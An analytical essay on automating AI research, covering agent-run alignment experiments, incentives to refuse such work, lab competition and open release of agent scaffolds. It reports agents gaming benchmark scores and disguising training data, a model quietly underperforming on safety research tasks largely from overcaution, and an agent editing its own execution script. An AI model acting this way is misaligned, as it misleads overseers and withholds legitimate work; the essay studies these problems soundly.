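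The agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers measured what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only some of the scores. A separate check rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

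All ten searches found a method that worked. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. They also improved scores on a benchmark unknown to the agents and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The results held up in nearly all comparisons using Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to draw bad behavior out of another over several turns.

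For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring also made it hard to succeed in one attempt, because an idea had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability check did so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

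Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference, even when each of the five agents got a different idea. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which varied starting points helped. But the newer agents began by reading a shared survey of the literature, which may already have given them what they needed.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others tried to disguise training data that imitated the benchmarks. The design probably helped keep the rate low, since agents handed over a trained model and never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

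In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the distance to a perfect Petri score, using some 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. This is the closest anyone in these studies came to an AI system aligning its successor, but the result overstates the agent's ability. The agent optimized for the same audit used to score its work, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only ten failures. The researchers also did not test whether such improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is fairer than the title of Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment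 failures* (2026).

### Less effort on safety research

Agents might also lag in alignment research because they put less effort into it. In September 2026, Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said he was "very worried" that GPT-6 Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it didn't like, Transformer reported. OpenAI confirmed in November that the model was underperforming, but did not confirm that it intended to sabotage anything.

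OpenAI gave Astra pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes the result that Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, reports that one OpenAI employee spent days using Astra to study sabotage by models without making progress, then switched to another model and progressed quickly.

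The most likely explanation for the gap is that Astra was too cautious. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half. When OpenAI excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap nearly disappeared. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, although it couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

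Alignment researchers often have to build deceptive models or write attacks on monitoring systems, so their work can look dangerous to a model trained to avoid harm. Souly and colleagues had already found that some models frequently refused to help with safety research. Researchers can see a refusal, but a model that quietly does less could lead them to conclude that a good idea doesn't work. OpenAI measured this problem only because it had a hidden checklist to compare against.

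### Which problems can have a trustworthy score

A trustworthy score needs a correct answer that the evaluator knows and the agent can't get at. The behavior also has to be the same in the test as in real use, and common enough to observe. Alignment problems differ a lot in how well they meet these conditions:

| Problem | Possible score | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | Share of attacks that fail | Attackers invent new ones |
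| Unsupported claims | Share of claims that a given source supports | The AI grader makes mistakes |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Performance gap recovered | People may err differently from a weak model |
| Honesty under pressure | How often the model contradicts what it says it believes | The model recognizes the test |
| Catching sabotage | Share of planted sabotage that a monitor finds | Real sabotage may look different |
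| Corrigibility | Disputed, because the definition is | A system may accept correction only when little is at stake |
| Absence of hidden aims | No direct one | A system with hidden aims can pass every test |

Planted sabotage is promising because researchers know what they planted, so they could have agents search for better monitors without first settling whether any model is honest. The AI Security Institute's researchers suggest similar ways to find known answers for fuzzy tasks. One is to test whether a method of checking helps non-specialists judge questions that otherwise only a specialist can judge. Another is to give agents the records of a finished research project, too recent for them to have learned its outcome, and see whether they reach sound conclusions.

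Agents are not yet much help in making the scores themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents are not good enough at locating hacks, which are places where research scores well without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Wen and colleagues think that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, which would mean that agents are still weak at the work that remains.

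Some failures are too new to have a benchmark, and others take too long to observe. An agent that trains a model for half an hour at a time can fit at most 96 training runs into 48 hours. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on its own for two days, the agent can test for it only once in that time. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

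The overall judgment that a model is safe to use is the hardest thing to score. Suppose researchers start by thinking it equally likely that a new model does or doesn't have a hidden aim, and ten papers each double the odds that it doesn't. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of a hidden aim falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than a single paper. The odds are then 2 to 1 and the chance of a hidden aim is 33%, so the overall judgment could be badly wrong even if every paper is correct as far as it goes.

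People can make this mistake without help from AI. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments led them to abandon the idea. The Institute's researchers expect the problem to be worse with agents, because copies of one model share the same blind spots and training on human approval doesn't remove errors that people fail to notice. With a sufficiently powerful AI system, people might discover such an error only after releasing the system.

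### The same agents in capabilities research

Almost nothing about the agents in these studies is specific to alignment. Wen and colleagues gave theirs ordinary tools for training models, a forum, a place to store code and a connection to the scoring system, and let them decide how to proceed. If the scoring system measured coding ability, the same agents would look for ways to make models better at coding. Someone could also turn the study by Chen and colleagues into a capabilities project by making its ability check the goal and changing little else.

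The methods that the agents discover vary in how much they would also help capabilities research. Training a model not to leak personal information does little for its abilities, but a good way to learn from unreliable labels would be valuable to any company short of expert data. Anthropic hopes that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision could be used to train agents to judge fuzzy research tasks, and agents with better research judgment would speed up capabilities work too.

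The benchmarks, audits and planted sabotage are much more specific to alignment. If the agents in the invented example above did scored work 100 times as fast as people, instead of 10, the speed-up of alignment research would rise only from 1.6 to 1.7, while that of capabilities research would rise from 5.3 to 9.2. If the agents stayed the same but 70% of alignment research had trustworthy scores, instead of 40%, the speed-up of alignment research would rise to 2.7 and that of capabilities research would not change.

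## Does it help if a researcher or laboratory refuses to do this work?

Some of the people who warn about automated AI research are also building it. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who helped develop The AI Scientist, co-wrote the September 2026 warning by Chan and colleagues. That year he also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to make AI that improves itself. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic also signed the warning, in a personal capacity according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

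Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, says he has lost sleep over his decision to do this work. He expects superintelligence to bring enormous benefits, including cures for all diseases, and thinks they will probably outweigh the harm. He believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. He also thinks methods from this research can make AI safer, such as Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates diverse hostile prompts to expose a model's weaknesses so that developers can fix them. He respects people who choose not to do this work.

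The appeal to benefits is weaker if self-improving AI is inevitable, because the cures would come without Clune's help. He could only make both the cures and the dangers arrive sooner. About 60 million people die each year. If self-improving AI prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a very generous assumption, a project that brought it forward by a month would save 5 million lives. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the project would be worthwhile if losing a month of preparation raised the chance of extinction by less than 5 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points.

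Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and thinks ten more years of preparation would halve it, would expect each lost month of preparation to add about 0.04 percentage points to the risk. They would narrowly favor the project, but would oppose it if they expected the cures to prevent only half of all deaths, or if they also counted future generations. The benefits are therefore a serious reason to do the work, but they can't justify it without some estimate of what the lost time is worth.

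### Who is doing the work

The large laboratories are the most important builders of systems that automate AI research. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards the same technology they warn about. The Los Angeles Times reports that xAI and Microsoft also plan to increasingly automate AI development.

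New companies have also formed for this purpose. Recursive Superintelligence launched in May 2026 with $650 million from investors, at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). In July it signed a $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's computers.

In October the company released Flint, a coding model small enough for a laptop. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido casi en su totalidad por otra* (2026) gives the company's account of how it was made. The company's research system, Eureka Machine, started from a design with 35 billion parameters and tried different configurations before choosing one with 40 billion, of which only 2.5 billion are active for each word. It then compressed the model and trained the compressed version to learn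 from the more precise one. A small team did this in under four months. By the company's own measurement, Flint solved 74.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. This is impressive for a laptop model, but it does not show that the company is speeding up the most advanced AI.

The subject now has a regular place at academic conferences. ICLR held a workshop called *AI with Recursive Self-Improvement* in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, and the workshop's site calls the subject "no longer a speculative vision". Clune was an invited speaker, Tencent and Meta were sponsors, and the organizers accepted 110 papers. They listed six aspects of self-improvement that papers could address, one of which was alignment, security and safety.

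*Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, by Neu and Paquette, lists no workshop with recursive self-improvement in its title at ICML in Seoul, the summer's other large machine-learning conference. Related workshops included the *3rd AI for Math Workshop*, which was about research agents that improve themselves, and *AI as a Tool for Mathematics, Computer Science, and Machine Learning*, which focused on helping human researchers rather than on AI that does research independently. Someone who wants to avoid automation research can therefore still work on AI tools for science, although the same tools may end up helping AI companies.

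### If someone else would take the job

If an engineer turns down a job at a company that builds research agents, the company will usually hire someone else. If that person is 95% as productive, the company loses 5% of one engineer's output, plus whatever it loses while the job is vacant. This is the argument from replaceability, and it is mostly right for ordinary jobs.

It is rarely completely right, though. When people refuse a kind of work, companies have to pay a little more to attract others, and at the higher pay they hire slightly fewer. Suppose a 1% rise in pay reduces the number of researchers companies want by d percent and increases the number willing to work by s percent. Each refusal then reduces the workforce by

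d ÷ (d + s)

of a person. If d is 1 and s is 3, four refusals remove one researcher. These numbers are invented, and d may well be smaller at companies that spend far more on chips than on staff. But a refusal has no effect at all only if companies would hire the same number at any price, or if the supply of willing researchers is unlimited.

The best researchers are scarce. Richard Socher, who runs Recursive Superintelligence, said in Amazon's announcement (2026) that the agreement would let the company do self-improving research "at a scale very few teams in the world are capable of". If that is true, the people on those teams are hard to replace. Founders who tell investors that their team is exceptional can't easily claim to critics that anyone else would have done the same work.

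Replaceability also fails for someone with a new idea that nobody else is close to having.

Finally, refusing can influence other people. If every two public refusals persuaded, on average, one more person to refuse publicly, and each new refusal had the same influence, each original refusal would result in two, including itself (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). A famous scientist could have a much larger effect, while an engineer who quietly declines a job offer probably has none. No one has measured this influence for automation research.

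A researcher's refusal may soon matter less because AI systems could replace the researcher. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, a test of how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results. On eight tasks from AI development, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. The test does not cover choosing which problem to study, so researchers who are good at that may stay scarce for longer. Clark cites the test as one reason he now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

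### Inevitable at what speed?

Clune's belief that someone will eventually build self-improving AI is reasonable. Such AI would be valuable, many groups are trying to build it, and a permanent worldwide ban would be very hard to maintain. But this doesn't mean that someone would build it just as soon if Clune, or any other particular researcher or group, refused to work on it.

His own forecast leaves plenty of room for the date to change. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that Clune gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. Slow defenses, such as new laws or vaccine factories, might be ready in time if it arrives in 2035 but not if it arrives in 2028.

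In their paper, Clune, Chan and colleagues also treat the pace as something people can affect. They warn that an intelligence explosion would leave less time to coordinate on slowing or giving up certain capabilities, a warning that would be pointless if nobody could slow anything. Clune could consistently reply that governments have this power and a single scientist doesn't. But then his reason for taking part is that he is replaceable, and the inevitability of the technology adds little to it.

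Whether forecasts of inevitability come true also depends partly on what the people who believe them decide to do. If many talented researchers join because they think the outcome is settled, the technology will arrive sooner and they will seem to have been right. A researcher can refuse without believing that nobody should ever build such systems, for example by declining until people understand present models much better and then reconsidering.

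### A laboratory that stops alone

A leading laboratory has more influence over the pace than any one researcher, but it can lose that influence by stopping. Lermen argues in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that when five or six companies compete, one that puts half its effort into safety will probably fall behind those that put more into capabilities. He says Anthropic does not have a big enough lead to "burn six months" and stay ahead.

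Suppose the leading laboratory is three months ahead of its closest rival and stops for six months. The rival catches up after three months and then moves ahead. At the end of the pause, the world's most advanced model is three months behind where it would have been, and the laboratory that stopped is three months behind its rival.

The leading laboratory could instead keep developing models but stop using AI to do the research. If this halved its speed while its rival kept its pace, the rival would catch up after six months. The most advanced model would again be three months behind where it would have been. Under these assumptions, a laboratory acting alone can delay the most advanced AI by no more than its lead. The delay would be longer if rivals relied on copying the leader's ideas or chose to follow its example. It would be shorter if frustrated staff moved to rivals.

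Three months could be useful for testing a dangerous model, but whether they are worth losing position for depends on how much more careful the laboratory is than whoever overtakes it. Lermen points out that Anthropic, which cares about safety to some extent, is also the most aggressive company in automating AI research. He suggests that people who take AI risk very seriously may come to believe they have to win. If so, having the most safety-minded company in front may improve the safety of this research less than supporters of that approach hope.

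Competition also sustains itself, because each of five laboratories can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, and all five then continue. Whether they could all stop depends on what each would do if the others stopped. If each would rather keep going and take the lead, promises to stop won't last without enforcement. If each would prefer to stop as long as the others did, the main obstacle is distrust, and a public offer to stop on that condition could help. Several AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, which suggests that some of them would prefer to stop if the others did, though such calls are easy to make. A laboratory that really does prefer this can push for coordinated limits while it continues to compete.

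None of this justifies starting another company. An existing laboratory can say that it would lose its influence by stopping, but a company that does not exist yet has no influence to lose. Its founders would have to show that they will make the whole field safer by enough to offset the danger of adding a competitor.

### Careful people on the inside

Clune wants people who care about safety to work on self-improving AI because he expects others to build it anyway. Insiders have advantages, since they see failures before the public does and can argue for delaying a model or publishing information about it. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) says that Anthropic released figures on AI's share of research and encouraged its competitors to publish similar ones.

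But the argument requires that insiders' technical work adds little to the pace, because someone equally skilled would have done it, and that their caution leads to different decisions than a replacement would have made. Both can be true of someone with authority over what gets built or released, but they are less likely to be true of a junior engineer who spends every day making research agents faster.

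Clune, who has authority as a co-founder, promises that his company will prioritize safety and increase its safety efforts as the technology becomes more powerful, but he doesn't name any result that would make the company stop. Without such a commitment, outsiders can't tell how his company would behave differently from a less careful one when safety becomes expensive.

People can also work at a laboratory without doing automation research. Schlak describes an OpenAI job advertisement for someone to prevent risks from self-improving systems. This work still helps the company, since better safeguards may let it automate more, but it helps much less directly than building the agents does.

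### Students, academic groups, start-ups and laboratories

The strongest critics think nobody should do this work. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the interview study with Field, founded a non-profit called Evitable to inform the public about AI. In Morning Answer Chicago's *David Krueger on AI*, he calls recursive self-improvement insane and says no one should be doing it. In the Los Angeles Times, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, says it is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Some people would refuse on principle, because they do not want to help cause a disaster even if others would cause it without them. For those who judge the choice by its effects, the answer depends a lot on who refuses.

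A student has little effect on the pace of progress today. A thesis topic has more effect on the student's skills and on who hires them afterward. Schlak mentions Zitong Yang, who defended a dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford in March 2026 and was about to join OpenAI by June. He doubts that today's models can improve themselves without people, mainly because they are bad at judging their own results. A student who chose to study how to check AI research would learn many of the same skills, so they would give up little by avoiding automation research at this stage, even if the benefit of refusing is small.

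Academic groups have less compute than companies, but they can develop new methods, and any company can use what they publish. A group with an original idea could therefore make a large difference by stopping, and its members can usually switch topics without closing the group. Academic groups also train students and help decide what their field considers respectable.

Academics often reply that open research helps everyone understand the risks. The organizers of *Scaling Self-Improving Foundation Models*, a 2025 ICLR workshop, expected that discussing the underlying principles would show where self-improvement methods fail and where misalignment is likely, without creating any immediate risk. This argument is a good defense of studying failures, but a much weaker defense of a paper whose main result is a better self-improving agent.

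For a start-up founded to build self-improving AI, refusing means closing or doing something else. Investors might move some of the money to a similar company and some to unrelated projects, but they could not immediately replace a team with rare skills. The best time to refuse is before the company exists, because its founders have not yet made promises to staff or investors and the field never gains another competitor.

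The leading laboratory would have the largest direct effect by refusing, because it could delay the most advanced model by up to the length of its lead. A laboratory in third place would not delay that model by stopping, but it would put less pressure on the two ahead of it. Either laboratory could also refuse only part of the work. For example, it could keep using coding agents under supervision but decline to train models specifically to choose research directions. This would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI assistance altogether, and it would keep people in charge of the decisions that have been hardest to automate.

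## Should the software that turns models into research agents be released openly?

Most academic groups and some companies that build research agents have published their scaffolds (the software that turns a model into an agent) in full. The harm this could do depends mostly on how much a scaffold adds to the model's abilities and how quickly others could write their own.

### What a release contains

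A published scaffold includes prompts, tools, a search procedure and sometimes logs of past runs, but not the model. Users connect the scaffold either to a model that a company hosts or to an open model that they download and run on their own chips.

The software that turns a model into a research agent can be very small. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, published autoresearch, which lets an agent edit a training script, train for about five minutes, check the result and try again. According to VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI*, autoresearch is a 630-line script, and Karpathy's stated goal is "the fastest research progress indefinitely and without any of your own involvement".

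An open scaffold doesn't include the model, so the model's developer keeps some control over what people can do with the scaffold. For example, when Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test Anthropic's strongest model, Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research, and no scaffold would have restored them. The developer loses that control when the scaffold runs on an open model.

### Measuring what a scaffold adds

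The simplest way to measure what a scaffold adds is to run the same model with and without it. On the easier competitions in MLE-bench, AIDE raised o1-preview's medal rate almost fivefold. But a fivefold gain on one test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on another.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Let C be the compute that developers used to train a model, and C′ the compute they would need to train a model that does equally well without the scaffold. The gain is

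C′ ÷ C.

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems alone and 60% with a scaffold. If training a model to solve 60% alone would take ten times as much compute, the scaffold's gain on those problems is 10.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower limit on the gain. For an agent scaffold called LATS, they found a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, though each answer took about 80 times as much computation.

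For anyone with few problems to solve, using the scaffold is much cheaper than training a model with more compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so ten times as much would cost about $500 million. If an answer costs one cent without the scaffold, a user who needs a thousand answers pays $800 with it instead of $10. Davidson and colleagues therefore expected that many people would be able to raise a model's capabilities beyond what its developer had tested. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of scaffolds, because extra training improves a model at most things, while the gain from LATS had been demonstrated on only one kind of problem.

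Scaffolds still have large effects in more recent measurements. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard. When one model appeared with several scaffolds, its best and worst scores differed by a median of 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from about 34% to 63% across nine scaffolds. When one scaffold appeared with several models, the median difference was 12 points. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold also differed, by a median of 5.4 points. Teams with better scaffolds may also have worked harder on everything else.

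Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared costs and found that, in the most extreme cases, a different scaffold made a model about 100 times cheaper to run at the same accuracy. Prices for a fixed level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so this saving equals roughly two years of progress. But most of the scaffolds in their data were for a single benchmark and may work badly elsewhere. On some tests, the same scaffold helped one model and hurt another.

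Small tests can exaggerate these differences. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by 0.267, or four tasks. The noise from running each task only once was about two tasks. Even with more data, estimates of how much the model and the scaffold each contribute depend on statistical assumptions, so *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) fits eight statistical models before choosing one.

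### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

Whether scaffolds are released openly would hardly matter if better models made them unimportant. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives some evidence that elaborate scaffolds no longer add much. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. METR usually measures it with two scaffolds of its own. The simpler one, ReAct, just lets the model act, look at the result and act again.

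METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have refined for their own models. It resampled the results many times. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

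The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues the opposite, that much of the recent gain in real-world ability came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. Both could be right, because people usually work alongside these products and correct them, whereas METR's tasks leave the agent alone. METR's result is more relevant to agents that do research unsupervised.

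Training can also partly substitute for a scaffold. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a small model trained by reinforcement learning beat GPT-4o with several scaffolds on 9 of 12 machine-learning tasks.

Elaborate search procedures may also be less valuable than they look. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods. One prompts a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other also shows the model some earlier programs that ran, without favoring the high-scoring ones. With a budget of $20 per problem, the second method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems.

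How people stated the problem made more difference. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Someone who downloads a search scaffold doesn't get the expertise to reformulate a problem this way.

Research scaffolds can still improve, at least for cheaper models. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had an agent spend eight days rewriting a pared-down version of AIDE, keeping Gemini 3 Flash as the model inside it. The rewrites raised the pared-down version's average score on a set of AI research tasks from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of a commercial agent that Weco AI had developed over two years. On four outside benchmarks, the best rewritten agent matched or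 exceeded the commercial one. This suggests that two years of private work on a scaffold gives only a weak advantage. However, the commercial agent itself proposed the rewrites, so an outsider with only the open version might not have got as far.

A simple scaffold probably gives a strong model most of the benefit that any scaffold could. Gundlach and colleagues disagree and expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, although they accept that future models might write whatever tools they need.

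### What developers have released

The main releases differ in how much they give outsiders:

| System | Date | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | August 2024 | Code and full experimental results |
| The AI Scientist, second version | April 2025 | Code |
| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | A description and results |
| OpenEvolve | May 2025 | Code that imitates AlphaEvolve |
| AlphaEvolve | December 2025 | A private preview for selected customers |
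| autoresearch | 2026 | Code |
| AlphaEvolve | July 2026 | A hosted service open to all customers |

Sakana AI published the code of The AI Scientist with its results, and Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* lists both versions as open source. AIDE and the Darwin Gödel Machine are also open.

Google DeepMind at first kept AlphaEvolve's code to itself. When it announced the system on 14 May 2025, Google planned an early access program for academics (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the code repository for OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to the next day. OpenEvolve's developer announced a working system on 20 May (Hugging Face, *OpenEvolve*, 2025). One of AlphaEvolve's published problems is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.635, and OpenEvolve reached 2.634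 using models that anyone could pay to use.

So imitating AlphaEvolve took six days. AlphaEvolve itself became generally available on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). By then the open imitation had been available for more than 13 months.

The developer copied the basic design in six days, but the copy was not necessarily as good. The circle problem was a favorable case, because the developer knew what score to aim for and changed the prompts partway through to suggest optimization techniques. AlphaEvolve's results on other problems have been harder to match. One such problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and the simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues reached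 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap may have little to do with its unreleased code.

Licenses don't restrict this kind of software much. OpenEvolve uses the Apache 2.0 license, and VentureBeat reports that autoresearch uses the MIT license. Both licenses let people use, change and sell the code for almost any purpose. RepoPilot, an automated scanner of code repositories, recommends that autoresearch add a license file, so users may not find its terms where they would normally look.

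### Openness as a way to reduce risk

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose organization started the group that became METR, argued in 2023 that more openness about language-model agents would reduce the risks from AI. He favored sharing test results, accounts of what agents do well and badly, and small design improvements that are hard to separate from those results. He was much less sure about improving agents for its own sake and said he would hesitate to do so deliberately. His argument therefore supports only part of a full release.

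He thought agents were an unusually safe way to build capable AI. A scaffold splits a task into steps that people can read. A better scaffold also lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which is less likely to deceive them.

He also worried that if developers neglected agents for too long, a small investment could produce a sudden jump in ability, because the easy improvements would still be available. Speeding up agents now would use up those improvements and slow later progress. He guessed that each day gained now would slow progress by about half a day later. He also guessed that for technical safety research, a day later, with powerful AI systems available to study, would be worth at least two days now. On these estimates, the extra half day later would at least make up for the day lost now. He expected the benefit to policy to be larger, since governments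 respond to what AI can already do.

Christiano's calculation looks less favorable in late 2026. Companies now invest heavily in coding agents, which leaves fewer easy improvements for later. AI is also speeding up research at Anthropic, which suggests that the valuable later days in his calculation have begun. Losing a day now is therefore worse than it was in 2023.

Christiano's point about readable steps has held up only in part. A critic objected at the time that developers would train agents to complete long tasks from start to finish, which would make their steps harder to follow. Models still write out much of their reasoning, as Christiano expected, but the written reasoning is incomplete, and developers now use reinforcement learning for some of what he expected scaffolds to do.

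A stronger argument for open release is that it lets outsiders examine the software. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) studies why agents waste experiments, and it uses AIDE and another agent, ML-Master, partly because their code was open. Closed systems are much harder to examine. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another imitation of AlphaEvolve, could be compared with the original only by using the numbers Google had reported.

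Safety researchers need scaffolds too, because a model can behave differently inside one. In about 60,000 safety tests, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold by itself explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. But its effect differed a lot between benchmarks, so the small average is a poor guide to any particular use. Scaffolds also affect how often agents cheat. On a set of chip-programming tasks, Srikanth and colleagues found that their starting agent gamed its score in 55% of cases, the final version in 32%, and the commercial agent in 39%. Outsiders who can test only the bare model would miss such differences.

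Supporters also hope that open scaffolds will keep a few companies from controlling all the best research agents. A good scaffold can make a cheap model more competitive, which helps universities and small firms. Gundlach and colleagues think the opposite effect is more likely, because a company such as Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other. Outsiders can't do this with a model they don't control. Open scaffolds may therefore spread access to research agents without much reducing the leading companies' advantage.

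### What a release makes harder to control

A company can shut down a hosted service or cut off one customer, but nobody can recall code that people have already copied. A developer who releases a harmless scaffold this year can't withdraw it next year, when users may connect it to a much more capable model.

Safeguards in a scaffold are also easy to remove. Sakana AI reports that The AI Scientist sometimes modified and launched its own execution script to improve its chance of success. A careful user would run such an agent in an isolated environment, with limits on its running time and network access. Anyone with the code can delete those limits, and a beginner may never set them up.

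Release also speeds up automation research by giving other groups something to build on. *MLE-World* (2026) describes AIDE as the basis of most later machine-learning engineering agents. MLE-World adds a model that learns to predict how an experiment will turn out, which is close to the research judgment that agents have lacked. Its developers could work on that problem without first writing their own agent. The same is true of the work on wasted experiments, which studies agents' faults but also offers a way to make agents more efficient, by sharing the lesson of one failed attempt with the rest of the search.

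### Who has the compute to use it

Autoresearch's experiments take about five minutes each, so someone with one chip can have an agent run about 100 overnight. Someone with 10,000 chips could use the same scaffold to run about a million in the same eight hours.

An ordinary company can still afford thousands of small experiments. Klarna's engineers used AlphaEvolve to explore nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius. Smaller groups can afford fewer runs. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because each full comparison cost more than $70. Weco AI couldn't afford the extra runs needed to test whether its rewritten agent was better than the commercial one at proposing further rewrites.

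Open scaffolds therefore let many more people do small-scale automation research, but few of them could test their results on the most advanced models. The pace at the frontier depends more on whether the leading laboratories learn anything from a release. A new idea would help those laboratories most, which is the outcome people worried about acceleration least want. If a published idea saves 10% of the compute that experiments need, for example, a university group with 8 chips gains the equivalent of less than one more chip, while a laboratory with 100,000 gains the equivalent of about 10,000.

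Most releases probably contain no such idea. The laboratories have their own scaffolds, built for models that outsiders can't modify, and they would probably learn little from another variant of AIDE. They can also read any open code, whereas outsiders see the laboratories' code only by accident, as when the scaffold behind Claude Code leaked. The danger comes mainly from the few releases that contain a new method, and the method's developers may be the only people who know how new it is.

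### Delayed, partial and vetted release

Google's staged release of AlphaEvolve lets it keep its prompts and search procedure private and refuse customers it distrusts. Customers of the hosted service run the evaluator on their own machines and send back only the scores. But a customer Google refused could have used OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation that appeared within a week of AlphaEvolve's announcement.

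Delaying a scaffold's release helps only if nobody can rebuild it in the meantime. Once a paper has explained the design, holding back the code for six months may slow others by only a few days, so a developer who wants a longer delay has to hold back the explanation as well.

Developers could also release a scaffold without the prompts, problem statements and evaluators that make it effective. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the circle problem, it reached its best known result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, and in one of three runs with almost no hints. Partial release would let others study the search procedure while slowing less expert users, but it would do little to slow a laboratory that can write its own hints.

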